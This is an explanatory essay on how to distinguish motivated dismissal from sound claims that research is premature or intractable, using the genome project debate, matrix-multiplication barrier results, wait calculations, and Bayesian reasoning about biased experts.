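# How to tell motivated dismissal from sound objections that research is too early or too hard

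## What it means to call a problem too early or too hard

Early research is work on a problem before its methods, instruments or object of study are mature. Researchers, funders and governments deciding whether to start such work face two standard objections. The tractability objection is that more work now would make little or no progress. The timing objection is that the same work would achieve more, or cost less, if researchers did it later. These objections are often correct, but someone who wants a project stopped, or who would rather not think about a problem, can raise them whatever the state of the field.

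The Human Genome Project drew objections of this sort at its start. The supporters' case went back to March 1986, when the Nobel laureate Renato Dulbecco argued in the journal *Science* that sequencing the genome would speed progress against cancer. *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter on the project's history, treats his article as most biologists' first encounter with the idea. In 1990 the US government was beginning to fund an effort to sequence all human DNA, at a projected $200 million a year for 15 years. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, circulated a letter of protest, and dozens of scientists then wrote to William Raub, acting director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. Altmann (1990), a graduate student at Berkeley, feared that the project would waste money that universities needed for training. Charles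 Buck, a young researcher at Utah, called it "ill-timed".

### Five claims under one phrase

"Too early" can cover at least five different claims, and an objection's wording can suggest a different claim from the one being made. In one letter, Buck called the sequencing project "ill-timed" because NIH was cutting back, and argued that spending three billion dollars on one project would push thousands of productive scientists out of work. In another, Eugene Gerner, a cancer biologist at the University of Arizona, asked NIH at least to delay the project until it had enough money to restore training and support for other research. Neither reason implies that sequencing itself would go better in a later year.

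Sometimes the speaker means that nobody has a method. The mild version is that the problem isn't ripe, meaning that existing knowledge and tools give no workable line of attack. Mathematicians and computer scientists occasionally have something stronger, a barrier result, which is a proof that a whole class of methods cannot solve a given problem. Either way, the objector has to say what the method is supposed to achieve. In 1990 laboratories could already read DNA, but critics of the human genome project doubted that a sequence would lead to a treatment. John Byers, a zoologist at the University of Idaho, pointed out that biologists had known the gene for sickle cell anemia and its sequence for over 20 years without finding a cure. Rechsteiner (1990), in *The human genome project*, made the same point about RAS, a protein with a role in tumors. Researchers had worked out its structure several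 years earlier, but no therapy had followed. The project could have a workable method for getting a sequence but none for getting cures.

The objection can also mean that a method exists but the data or instruments do not. One early estimate was that sequencing the human genome would take 100 years. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*, that would have been about right with 1985 technology, but better tools cut the work to 15 years. Claims about missing instruments nearly always carry the unstated condition "with the tools we have", so whether to wait depends largely on where better tools will come from. Little is lost by waiting if other industries will build them anyway, but waiting gains nothing if nobody will build them until someone funds the early work.

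A pure timing objection accepts that the work can succeed but holds that it would be cheaper or more productive later. Christopher Mathews, who chaired the biochemistry department at Oregon State University, came close to making this objection. Mathews wanted researchers to make a high-resolution map of the genome first, then sequence the interesting regions without rushing. Mathews also worried about grants, but the argument about the order of work doesn't depend on that worry. It depends on a forecast, either of prices or of what researchers would learn from the map, and outsiders can compare such a forecast with past trends.

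The dispute over "model welfare", unlike the one over the genome, includes the claim that the problem may never arise. Some academics study model welfare, the idea that people may owe moral consideration to AI systems that have some chance of being conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this "both premature, and frankly dangerous" in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025). "Premature" suggests that a right time will come. But in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argued that AIs are not conscious and that consciousness may arise only in living systems, in which case the right time will never come. Judging that claim requires an estimate of how likely the problem is, how bad it would be, and how much warning people would get, and neither the maturity of the methods nor the cost of the work settles it. Calling the research "dangerous" is a separate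 objection, since tractable research can still do harm. Suleyman's concern is that this research feeds users' delusions and divides society over AI rights.

Most of the 1990 letters made a simpler objection, that other work matters more. The writers calculated that $200 million a year would pay for about 1,000 ordinary grants to individual investigators. Bruce Blazar, a pediatric cancer specialist at the University of Minnesota, wanted the money for cancer and AIDS research. Several writers also argued that some 95% of human DNA is "junk" because it does not code for proteins. This is the same kind of objection because it concerns how much the result would be worth, and its strength would not change if sequencing posed no technical difficulty.

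Only missing methods, missing instruments and falling costs bear on whether a problem is too hard or too early. Doubting that a problem will arise, or preferring other work, can be an excellent reason not to fund something, but it calls for different evidence. A thousand good grant applications going unfunded does not show that sequencing was premature, and rapid improvement in sequencing machines does not address the objection that the sequence is useless. Supporters can make the same mistake in reverse. Dulbecco's argument about cancer supported the value of the sequence but did not establish whether 1986 was the year to start.

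### Motivated reasoning

The standard account of why people make these claims comes from psychology. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, used "motivation" for any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and separated two kinds. A person with an accuracy goal wants to be correct, whatever the answer is, and so tends towards the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate to the problem. A person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion, and so tends towards the ones they consider most likely to produce it.

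A person can have directional and accuracy goals at once. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) notes that some writers call all reasoning motivated, but most reserve the term for cases where directional goals outweigh accuracy goals and bias the result. The narrower sense is the useful one for disputes over research, because nearly every scientist who objects to a project also wants to be right about it.

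Motivated reasoning in this sense is reasoning biased toward a conclusion the reasoner wants. It is more constrained than wishful thinking because, on Kunda's account, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search memory for facts and rules that support the desired conclusion, and sometimes combine these into new beliefs. They accept the conclusion if the case looks good enough, but often accept the unwelcome answer if they can't build one. They don't notice that they consulted only part of what they know, and that they might have built the opposite case if they had wanted a different conclusion. In Kunda's example, a student who wants to believe in future academic success recalls past successes more readily than failures.

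A biologist worried about a grant could go through the same steps with the genome. Sickle cell anemia and RAS come to mind more easily than cases where a sequence did help, which may not come to mind at all. Every fact the biologist cites is true, and the biologist sincerely believes the conclusion. From outside, this can look exactly like honest reasoning from different prior beliefs, a problem known as observational equivalence. Even a change of mind can be hard to interpret. The geneticist David Botstein warned a national meeting in 1986 against "mindless big science" but, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts, quickly came to see the project's value and helped to win support for it. That fits Kunda's picture of a reluctant reasoner giving way to good arguments, but it fits equally well with someone who had no directional goal and learned something.

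### Self-deception and strategic doubt

Motivated dismissal means rejecting research because one wants the rejection to be right or wants others to accept it. Someone who does this may have deceived themselves into believing the objection, or may voice it only for its effect on an audience.

Work on the politics of science makes a related distinction between intellectual and politicized skepticism. Intellectual skepticism aims at a better understanding of the topic. Politicized skepticism is doubt expressed in public for some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation or protecting a budget. The best-known examples come from companies. From the 1950s, the tobacco industry claimed that the science linking smoking to cancer was unresolved and that governments should therefore delay action. It aimed this message at officials and the public much more than at other scientists. ExxonMobil is an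 especially clear case of a gap between belief and public statement, because its own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity professed doubt about it.

The two distinctions do not match exactly, because politicized skepticism may be entirely sincere and a single statement can have both an intellectual and a political purpose. Rechsteiner asked readers to write to NIH, the White House science adviser and two senators, and suggested that 5,000 letters would have a significant effect. This appeal was political by the definition just given, because it aimed to cut back a project. But it was open and gave reasons, and nothing in it suggests that Rechsteiner privately believed anything else. Politicized skepticism is deceptive only when speakers hide what they believe or what they are trying to achieve.

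### What each side stands to gain

Objectors' most obvious private interest is in protecting their money and jobs, and in 1990 many of them mentioned it themselves. Rechsteiner reported a personal NIH priority score of between 10 and 15%, at a time when an assistant professor at Michigan State University said that one review panel could fund only 13 or 14% of applications. Samuel Cukierman, who was trying to get tenure at the University of California, Riverside, had just learned that NIH would not fund an application it had rated highly. These writers had a private interest in the lost grants, but their public argument was also about those grants, so the interest alone cannot discredit the argument.

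Other motives are less visible. Researchers in a field hurt by failed predictions may disown ambitious work to protect the field's reputation, and a company may want to protect its profits. Some people want peace of mind and would prefer an alarming problem to be too distant to think about. Others doubt a problem because they dislike its likely remedy, which is called solution aversion. Hutmacher and colleagues add everyday triggers, such as saving effort and continuing something enjoyable, though they think a threat to a person's identity may lie behind many of these.

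Supporters of early research have just as much to gain. A new field brings grants, posts and status to those who enter it first, and a scientist who has spent ten years on a neglected problem has a strong motive to believe it is important. Companies can also gain, because voicing concern about a risk makes them look responsible. The genome project's critics attributed such motives to its supporters. Bernard Davis traced the program to an Energy Department administrator who wanted to bring "big science" into biomedicine, rather than to geneticists with a pressing need. Don Gray accused the department of chasing headlines and funds, and John Robyt accused the project's promoters of greed and egotism.

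In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan reports evidence that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning too. He adds that seeing it only in people who disagree with us may itself be a symptom of it.

### Motive and soundness are separate questions

An objection is sound if the evidence available at the time supports it and it supports the conclusion the objector draws, whatever the eventual outcome. Janet Stavnezer, a molecular geneticist at the University of Massachusetts, wrote in 1990 that she knew no scientists who thought the genome project was a good idea. Years later, after the genome had been sequenced, she told NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, that it had been "a most important and wonderful project". Whether her original objection was sound depends on what she could have known in 1990.

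Soundness and motive can combine in four ways. The examples here are invented, and all concern a mid-1980s proposal to start sequencing the genome immediately.

| | Sound objection | Unsound objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivated objector** | A laboratory head who fears for a grant shows that current machines would need a century, and advises against buying them in bulk. | The same laboratory head insists that no machine will ever be much faster, and gives no reason. |
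| **Unmotivated objector** | An engineer with no stake shows from price trends that a three-year wait would halve the bill at little cost to medicine. | An engineer with no stake treats the century as fixed and concludes that nobody should ever try. |

Evidence about the laboratory head's grant is not evidence about machine speeds, or vice versa. Logically, any motive can go with an argument of any quality. Motivated objectors may still be wrong more often than others, but only evidence about actual objectors could establish that.

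## When postponing research is the right choice

An engineer who advises waiting three years for cheaper sequencing machines may well be giving good advice. Early researchers use worse tools than later ones and know less about what they are looking for. Some of their work will answer the wrong question, and other people would have done some of the rest anyway. The same scientists could have spent that time on problems that already have a method. A funder can usually start a delayed project later but can't recover the years spent on one that began too soon. Someone can therefore believe a problem is serious and still favor postponing work on it.

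For some kinds of research this argument is decisive. Its strength depends on whether researchers have a workable way to approach the problem, how fast the tools are improving and why, how likely an easy solution is, and what would be lost by waiting.

### Ripeness

In the early 1960s Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, proposed criteria for deciding which sciences should get public money. In *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964), he expected science to need more than society could afford, so that governments would have to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography. He separated criteria internal to a field from external ones. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* lists the internal criteria as whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent.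 The external criteria are technological, scientific and social merit. The physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all of these in Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters* (1964), though he disagreed with Weinberg on another point.

Of Weinberg's criteria, only "ready for exploitation" concerns whether research is too early. A field can have great social merit but no way to make progress, or good methods for answering questions nobody needs answered. Most of the 1990 letters against the genome project were, in Weinberg's terms, about external merit. Readiness is the right test for a claim that research is too early, but there is no agreed way to measure it, and the people best able to judge it are usually those who would receive the money.

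Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Labs, argued in his 1986 talk "You and Your Research" that a problem needs more than large consequences to be important. It also needs a reasonable attack, meaning a line of work with a real chance of progress. By this rule, time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems, however valuable they would be, and Bell Labs was right to leave them alone.

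Hamming's rule suits a scientist deciding what to do next year better than it suits a funder, because somebody has to find the first way to attack a problem. Hamming partly addresses this in his description of great scientists, who keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way into one of them. Waiting this way still requires someone to watch the problem, so the rule doesn't support an objector who wants nobody to do even that.

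Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, used the word "premature" differently. In a 1972 article, he called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was the finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues, published in 1944, that DNA carries hereditary traits in bacteria. Chemists then thought DNA was a monotonous molecule. According to Stent, geneticists could not see how it could hold information, so for years they did little with the result. But Avery's experiments were feasible at the time and correct, so prematurity in Stent's sense is no reason to avoid the work. At most, it supports the objection that a result may go unused until someone supplies the missing steps, and that it might be better to work on those first.

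Philosophers of science separate accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending time on it. Larry Laudan made the distinction prominent in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He argued that scientists can rationally pursue a theory with less support than its rival if it has recently been solving problems faster. People who object to early research often ignore this distinction and conclude that nobody should study a problem because the evidence for it is thin. Thin evidence is a good reason not to accept a claim, but research is how we get more evidence. To oppose the research, the objector has to argue that it is likely to yield too little for the time and money it would take. Supporters blur the distinction too, when they treat able people joining a field as strong evidence for its central claims. Joining shows that those people thought the field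 worth pursuing, but it is only weak evidence that the claims are true.

### Barrier results and matrix multiplication

The best evidence that a problem has no workable approach would be a proof. Barrier results come closest, and some give an exact number. *Barriers for rectangular matrix multiplication* (2020) defines a barrier as a limit on the best bound that a given method can produce. Matrix multiplication has a long series of barrier results, and its central question was closed in 2026, so we can now compare what the barriers ruled out with what happened.

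The modern history of matrix multiplication research begins with a failed attempt to prove that the problem was hard. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Researchers want to know the smallest power of n that any method can approach, called the exponent, which can't be less than 2 because the answer has n² entries. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), he couldn't find a proof and eventually realised that seven are enough. Applying his method to larger and larger blocks brings the exponent down to about 2.81.

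Researchers set later records indirectly, starting from a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers that can encode a computation. They look for one that takes few operations to compute but whose high powers contain many matrix multiplications. In the "laser method", which Strassen introduced in the 1980s, they take one of these powers and set some variables to zero until the remaining multiplications no longer overlap. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd applied a stronger version to a family of tensors now named after them, and in 1990 reached an exponent of 2.3755. Their record lasted 20 years. Then Andrew Stothers, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and François Le Gall analysed higher powers of the same tensors, up to the 32nd, and lowered the exponent to 2.3729. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), Le Gall calls the numerical gains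 since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain".

Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, proved that repeating the standard analysis on ever higher powers could never reach an exponent of 2.3725. They also proved that a much wider class of variants, which allowed other ways of merging the pieces, could not reach 2.3078. Le Gall, who held the record at the time, had helped show that his own approach was nearly exhausted.

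Later papers proved stronger limits. In *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2018) defined a "Galactic method" that included the laser method and its main competitor. They showed that it could not bring the exponent down to 2 with a large class of tensors resembling Coppersmith and Winograd's. In *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication*, Alman (2018) showed that even a "Universal Method" that substantially generalizes all the known approaches could not bring the exponent below 2.16805 with any Coppersmith-Winograd tensor.

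In 2018, a critic could have cited several theorems to argue that fast matrix multiplication was a dead end. Researchers kept trying variations, and by 2026 the best published bound on the exponent from this line of work was 2.371177. That was below 2.3725, the limit proved for a narrow class of methods, but still far above 2.3078, the limit proved for a broader class.

The question was then settled within two months, during a wider run of AI results in mathematics. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in late September that the exponent is below 2.258, lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2, and proved on November 24 that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Mathematicians soon re-proved the October result. For example, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*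 (Pass, 2026) turned it into an explicit algorithm. OpenAI also wrote a computer-checkable proof of the exact value in the language Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild of that proof passed two separate checking programs.

An exponent of 2.25 is well below 2.3078, so the new method must lie outside the class that Ambainis and colleagues studied. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains how. When pieces of a tensor overlap, the same index can act as a row number in one piece and a column number in another. This clash keeps the pieces from combining into one larger multiplication, so the laser method discards some of them. OpenAI's method first multiplies the tensor by an auxiliary one, which encodes a simple kind of polynomial multiplication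 and cancels out at the end. The clashing pieces can then merge, at least in the limit of very high powers.

This makes a large difference even with old tensors. On the tensor for which Strassen invented the laser method, it improves the bound from 2.479 to 2.322. OpenAI's September proof mainly used one of the Coppersmith-Winograd tensors. Ambainis and colleagues had calculated that the standard analysis could never get a bound below about 2.618 with that tensor, and the new method got 2.258.

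Li finds that neither the 2014 limits nor those on the Galactic method apply to the new argument, because it does not have the form they assume. The argument is still within the scope of the Universal Method, so the Coppersmith-Winograd tensors still cannot give anything below 2.16805. This never ruled out 9/4, which is larger. The October proof also used different tensors, which encode polynomial multiplication. Nobody knew of any barrier for that family as a whole, even to reaching 2, and Li suggests that this may explain in hindsight why the proof uses it.

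The barrier theorems are all correct, but it would have been a mistake to read them as limits on matrix multiplication itself, because they apply only to particular methods. In 2014 they supported a strong tractability objection to one research programme, since analysing still higher powers in the standard way could improve the exponent by at most 0.0004. They gave no reason to stop looking for faster multiplication and were, if anything, a reason to try other methods.

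A barrier can also equal the true limit. In October 2026, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that no combination of the new proof's ingredients, under the rules the paper set out, gives an exponent below 9/4. The 2014 barrier was the same kind of result, but almost 0.06 higher. A month later, OpenAI's lower bound for all algorithms showed that the true exponent is 9/4. Nobody could have told from the barriers alone which of them marked a real limit. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. A sceptic who said in 2014 that nobody would ever reach 2 would have been right, but the theorems available at the time did not establish it.

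### The wait calculation

Postponing research can be right when a method exists but the tools are slow and improving. Andrew Kennedy analysed a pure case of this in a 2006 paper on interstellar travel in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. A crew that leaves for Barnard's Star, about six light years away, can't upgrade its engines on the way, so a later crew with better engines may overtake it. Kennedy showed that with steady progress, waiting helps only up to a certain date, because eventually another year of progress saves less than a year of travel.

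The same calculation works for research. Suppose a task would take 10 years at today's speed, tools get 20% faster every year, and a team has to keep the tools it starts with. If the team waits w years, it finishes w + 10/1.2^w years from now. It finishes earliest by waiting 3.3 years. Tools are then 1.8 times as fast, so the work takes 5.5 years and the team finishes 8.8 years from now instead of 10. At this rate of progress, a team finishes soonest if it waits while the task would take more than about 5.5 years and starts once it would take less. If tools improve by only 5% a year, the threshold rises to about 20 years, so a team with a 10-year task should start immediately.

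The result changes if the team can upgrade its tools midway, because then every year of work goes faster than the one before.

| | Finishes after | Years of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Tools locked in, start now | 10 years | 10 |
| Tools locked in, wait 3.3 years | 8.8 years | 5.5 |
| Tools upgradable, start now | 5.7 years | 5.7 |
| Tools upgradable, wait 3.3 years | 7.1 years | 3.8 |

With upgrades, waiting never makes the project finish sooner. It delays the result by 1.4 years and saves 1.9 years of labour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a year's delay would do. Waiting is probably a bad choice for a treatment that would save many lives each year, but it might be fine for a catalogue of distant galaxies. If people need the result within six years, only the team that starts now will have it in time.

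Whether to postpone research depends a lot on whether starting commits anyone to today's tools. Building a particle accelerator does, and so does buying sequencing machines in bulk. But a mathematician who starts with this year's software can switch to next year's.

Long tasks strengthen the case for waiting, even if a team can upgrade its tools as it works. Suppose again that tools improve by 20% a year, and that the genome would take 100 years without those improvements, as estimated early on. A team that starts today and upgrades as it goes completes less than 30% of the task in the first decade and finishes in 16.2 years. A team that waits ten years before starting finishes 17.5 years from today, only 1.3 years later, and works for 7.5 years instead of 16.2. I think this is the best quantitative argument for patience, and it doesn't depend on doubting that the research will succeed.

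All these figures hold only if someone else builds the better tools. If the tools depend on the team's own work or orders, waiting 3.3 years just moves the finish from 10 years to 13.3. The same happens when every laboratory waits for another to develop the tools. Kennedy also cautioned that if the rate of growth changes, leaving earlier may turn out to have been better.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

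The wait calculation requires an estimate of how long the task will take, and reasonable estimates for an unsolved problem can differ by a factor of a thousand. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, proposed a simple model for such problems.

Suppose that a solution will take between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, and that nobody can say where in that range. The model spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude (a log-uniform distribution), so there is a 25% chance that the problem takes between 1 and 10 researcher-years, a 25% chance that it takes between 10 and 100, and so on. The chance that a field has succeeded after n researcher-years is then log₁₀(n)/4. Ten more researcher-years add 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success if the field has already done 10, but only 0.1 if it has done 1,000.

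Early failures change this only slightly. If the first 10 researcher-years have produced nothing, the chance that the next 10 succeed is 10%. A 50% chance that the problem has no solution would halve the benefit of going from 10 to 20 researcher-years, to 3.8 percentage points, but that could still be well worth the money.

Someone who objects that ten more researcher-years on a neglected problem would achieve almost nothing is claiming that the difficulty almost certainly doesn't lie between 10 and 20 researcher-years. In effect, they are denying that the problem could have an easy solution. Saying that the problem is probably very hard isn't enough to support this objection, because the model already gives a 50% chance that solving it takes more than 100 researcher-years.

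Objectors can sometimes defend this denial. Many capable people may have tried the obvious ideas, a barrier result may rule out the easy methods, or an experiment may need more energy than any machine could supply. But suppose an objector has good reason to think the problem will take between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years. Ten more researcher-years in a new field would then be useless, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise the chance of solving the problem by 30 percentage points. A strong argument against a small programme may therefore also be a strong argument for a very large one.

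Supporters can misuse the model too. The even spread is an assumption, and it would be absurd to assign a 25% chance of building a starship in ten researcher-years. The model also lumps together effort spent on different methods. By 2026 researchers had spent decades on the Coppersmith-Winograd tensors and had gotten most of what the standard methods could get from them, but this was weak evidence about methods nobody had tried.

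### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that different kinds of work within a field have different best times. People who argue about timing often treat a field as one thing that should start now or later. Ord was writing about risks that could destroy humanity or its long-term prospects, but most of the factors he considers apply to any problem that is some way off.

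Ord's reason for working later is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a problem is, the harder it is to tell what it will look like. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It might then become clear that AI was not the most serious risk, that a different part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers might also do the same job more easily with better tools. People take this argument to its limit when they propose leaving AI safety research to later AI systems. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

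Other kinds of work gain from an early start:

- Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction. If it is training specialists when it needs generalists, an early correction saves more than a late one.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. People who make these gains early have longer to use them.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord suggests that an hour spent on recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warns that a movement which grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
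- Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If a solution needs eight discoveries in sequence and each takes a year, a thousand researchers who start three years before the deadline will be too late.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, the extent to which steps must be done in sequence, because examples from business suggested that it matters over a couple of years at most. That worry is fair for construction and software projects. Basic research may well have longer sequences, but anyone who relies on this should name the steps.

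On balance, Ord favoured growth and course setting in the following decade, with most of the direct research coming later. He allowed for some early research that would show whether a risk was credible, or give the subject enough academic standing to attract others. One reader replied that concrete research also teaches people things they can't learn from planning, and that a movement needs some real work to form around. These are reasons to do a little research early, but most of the case for waiting still holds.

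The advice also depended on a forecast. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. If the date is nearer, direct work becomes more urgent, because researchers can see the problem more clearly and growth has less time to produce benefits.

Ord later gave another reason for early direct work, which he credited to Cotton-Barratt. If a problem arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work will have made more difference. We can estimate the size of this effect with Cotton-Barratt's model of difficulty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the problem arrives when the field has done only 10 researcher-years of work, and a 95% chance that it arrives after 1,000. Adding ten researcher-years now raises the chance of solving the problem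 by 7.5 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, or 0.48 on average. Adding them later helps only in the second case, and raises the chance by 0.10 points on average, about a fifth as much.

Ord's guess about nearsightedness can reverse this conclusion. If early research is only a tenth as useful, the average benefit of doing it now falls to 0.06 points, and waiting is better. Early research becomes the better choice again if the chance of an early arrival is above about 9%. The inputs are invented, but the choice really is sensitive to that chance. Two people who agree on everything else could reach opposite conclusions because one puts it at 5% and the other at 15%.

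### What a sound objection has to state

"Too hard" and "too early" are incomplete objections. Someone who says a problem is too hard needs to name the method that fails and the result it fails to produce, and say whether the evidence counts against other methods too. If the proposal is for a small effort, they also need a reason to think a small effort can't solve the problem.

Someone who says that it is too early needs to state:

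- what will be better later, by roughly how much and by when
- who will bring about the improvement if this research doesn't
- what starting now would waste or lock in
- what the delay would cost, including the chance that the problem arrives ahead of schedule
- which tasks should go ahead anyway, such as training, a pilot study or keeping watch
- what event should end the wait

The last item is the easiest for an outsider to check. If no improvement in tools or knowledge would persuade the objector to start, the objection isn't about timing, and the objector should defend the real objection instead. Supporters have to answer the same questions about their case for starting.

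## What an objector's motive shows about the objection

A critic who says what will improve, by when, and who will improve it has given an argument that others can check. Many disputes about early research never reach such specifics, because each side starts explaining why the other holds its view. In the genome dispute, each side could accuse the other of wanting money, but neither accusation was evidence of how fast sequencing machines would improve.

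### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. In an essay first published in 1941, the writer C. S. Lewis complained about a version of this. He thought that people no longer showed that an opponent was wrong, but assumed it and went straight on to explain how the opponent had become so silly. Lewis called this habit Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

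Lewis imagined doing his accounts, concluding that he had a large bank balance, and being suspected of wishful thinking. To settle the matter, the doubter has to check the arithmetic rather than study Lewis's psychology. If the arithmetic is right, Lewis's wishes are irrelevant. They may help to explain a mistake, but only once the doubter has found one.

Finding a flaw in an objector's argument doesn't show that the conclusion is false. A laboratory head may give a worthless argument that sequencing is premature, and it may still be premature for reasons they never mentioned.

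Lewis's example works because the doubter can see the accounts. If Lewis instead wanted a loan and the lender had only his word for the balance, his motive to exaggerate would matter a good deal. Most people who hear an expert call a problem intractable are in the lender's position, since they can't redo the expert's reasoning.

### Relying on an expert's word

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when we can reasonably discount what someone tells us because we think they are biased. He takes an example from another philosopher, David Christensen. You are at a school music contest and feel sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel, but the man next to you thinks the opposite. Then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can now give his opinion less weight without assuming that you were right about Kirsten. Parents are poor judges of their own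 children's playing, and he might well have said the same if Aksel had played badly.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a problem is intractable, and then an expert says it is. Suppose also that experts like this one call a problem intractable 90% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't. Given 100 intractable problems and 100 tractable ones, they would call 90 of the intractable problems and 20 of the tractable ones intractable. So 90 of the 110 problems they call intractable are, and your estimate should rise from 50% to about 82%.

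Now suppose the experts would lose funding if the research went ahead, and this makes them call 70% of tractable problems intractable. They would then call 160 of the 200 problems intractable and be right about 90 of them. Your belief that a problem is intractable should rise only to 56% when they say it is. The table shows the result for several error rates, with the other figures unchanged.

| How often the expert calls a tractable problem intractable | Your belief that the problem is intractable, after the expert says so |
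|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 90% | 50% |

These rates are invented, but they show why we need some idea of how much a motive changes what people say, and not only whether they have one. A motive that raises the error rate from 20% to 25% makes little difference, but if it raises the rate to 70%, we can hardly rely on the expert's word.

Even in the last row, your belief that the problem is intractable doesn't fall below 50%, because an expert who would call it intractable in any case has told you nothing. A motivated objection is a sign that the research is promising only if the objector speaks up more often against tractable projects than against intractable ones. This can happen, since a rival laboratory may not bother to attack a project it expects to fail. If it objects to 60% of tractable projects and 30% of intractable ones, hearing its objection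 should lower your belief that the project is intractable from 50% to 33%. But you would need evidence beyond its motive that the rival behaves this way.

Several interested experts can together provide useful evidence if they reach their views independently. Five experts with the 70% error rate would raise belief to 78%, slightly less than one expert with the 20% rate would. But experts who fear for the same budget or read each other's letters are not independent, and five of them may provide little more evidence than one. The 1990 letters to NIH were good evidence that many biologists objected, but because they followed Rechsteiner's appeal, they were much weaker evidence of what a typical biologist thought.

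A listener may also have to discount experts who aren't biased. As Ballantyne notes, a juror knows that a lawyer will find experts who support the lawyer's side. Suppose a group that opposes a project consults ten independent experts with the 20% error rate and quotes only one who calls the problem intractable. Even if the problem is tractable, the group has an 89% chance of finding at least one such expert. The quotation should raise your belief that the problem is intractable only to 53%, even though the expert is honest and has no stake in the matter. Listeners should likewise discount a quotation when a project's supporters pick the most optimistic of ten experts.

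### Statements against interest

The top row of the table fits an expert who has something to lose by calling the problem intractable, such as the head of the laboratory that would get the money. Few people in that position would say so if it weren't true, so the statement raises belief to 95%. US federal courts reason in a similar way. They usually exclude hearsay but make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing they were true.

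A biased critic's concession can therefore be strong evidence that a problem is tractable. Suppose a critic with a grant at stake calls 98% of intractable problems intractable, but also says the same of 70% of tractable ones. If the chance that a problem is intractable starts at 50%, this critic's concession that it is tractable lowers the chance to 6%. The same concession from the expert with the 20% error rate would lower it only to 11%.

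It is hard to know what someone's interests are. A researcher who declares an old programme hopeless may be about to ask for money for a new one. A leading figure who says that a problem is extraordinarily hard makes their own failure to solve it look better. Before concluding that a statement goes against the speaker's interests, it helps to ask what they might gain from it, including attention.

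François Le Gall had interests on both sides when he helped to show that his own approach to matrix multiplication was nearly exhausted. The result lowered the approach's prospects, but it also gave him a publication. Nobody had to work out which interest was stronger, because he and his coauthors published a proof.

### Checking the argument

An expert's opinion is useful to an outsider as a sign of reasons the outsider can't see. Once those reasons are stated in full and someone has checked them, the expert's opinion and motives add little. Anyone could look up whether Rechsteiner was right that work on RAS had produced no therapy, and the answer didn't depend on how NIH had scored his latest application.

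The main exception is that a motivated speaker may leave things out. Omissions can't make a valid proof invalid, because its conclusion still follows when we add more premises. But most arguments about whether research is premature rest on examples and trends, and the omitted facts can overturn such arguments. For example, how much RAS and sickle cell anemia showed about the value of a sequence depended on how many cases had gone the other way.

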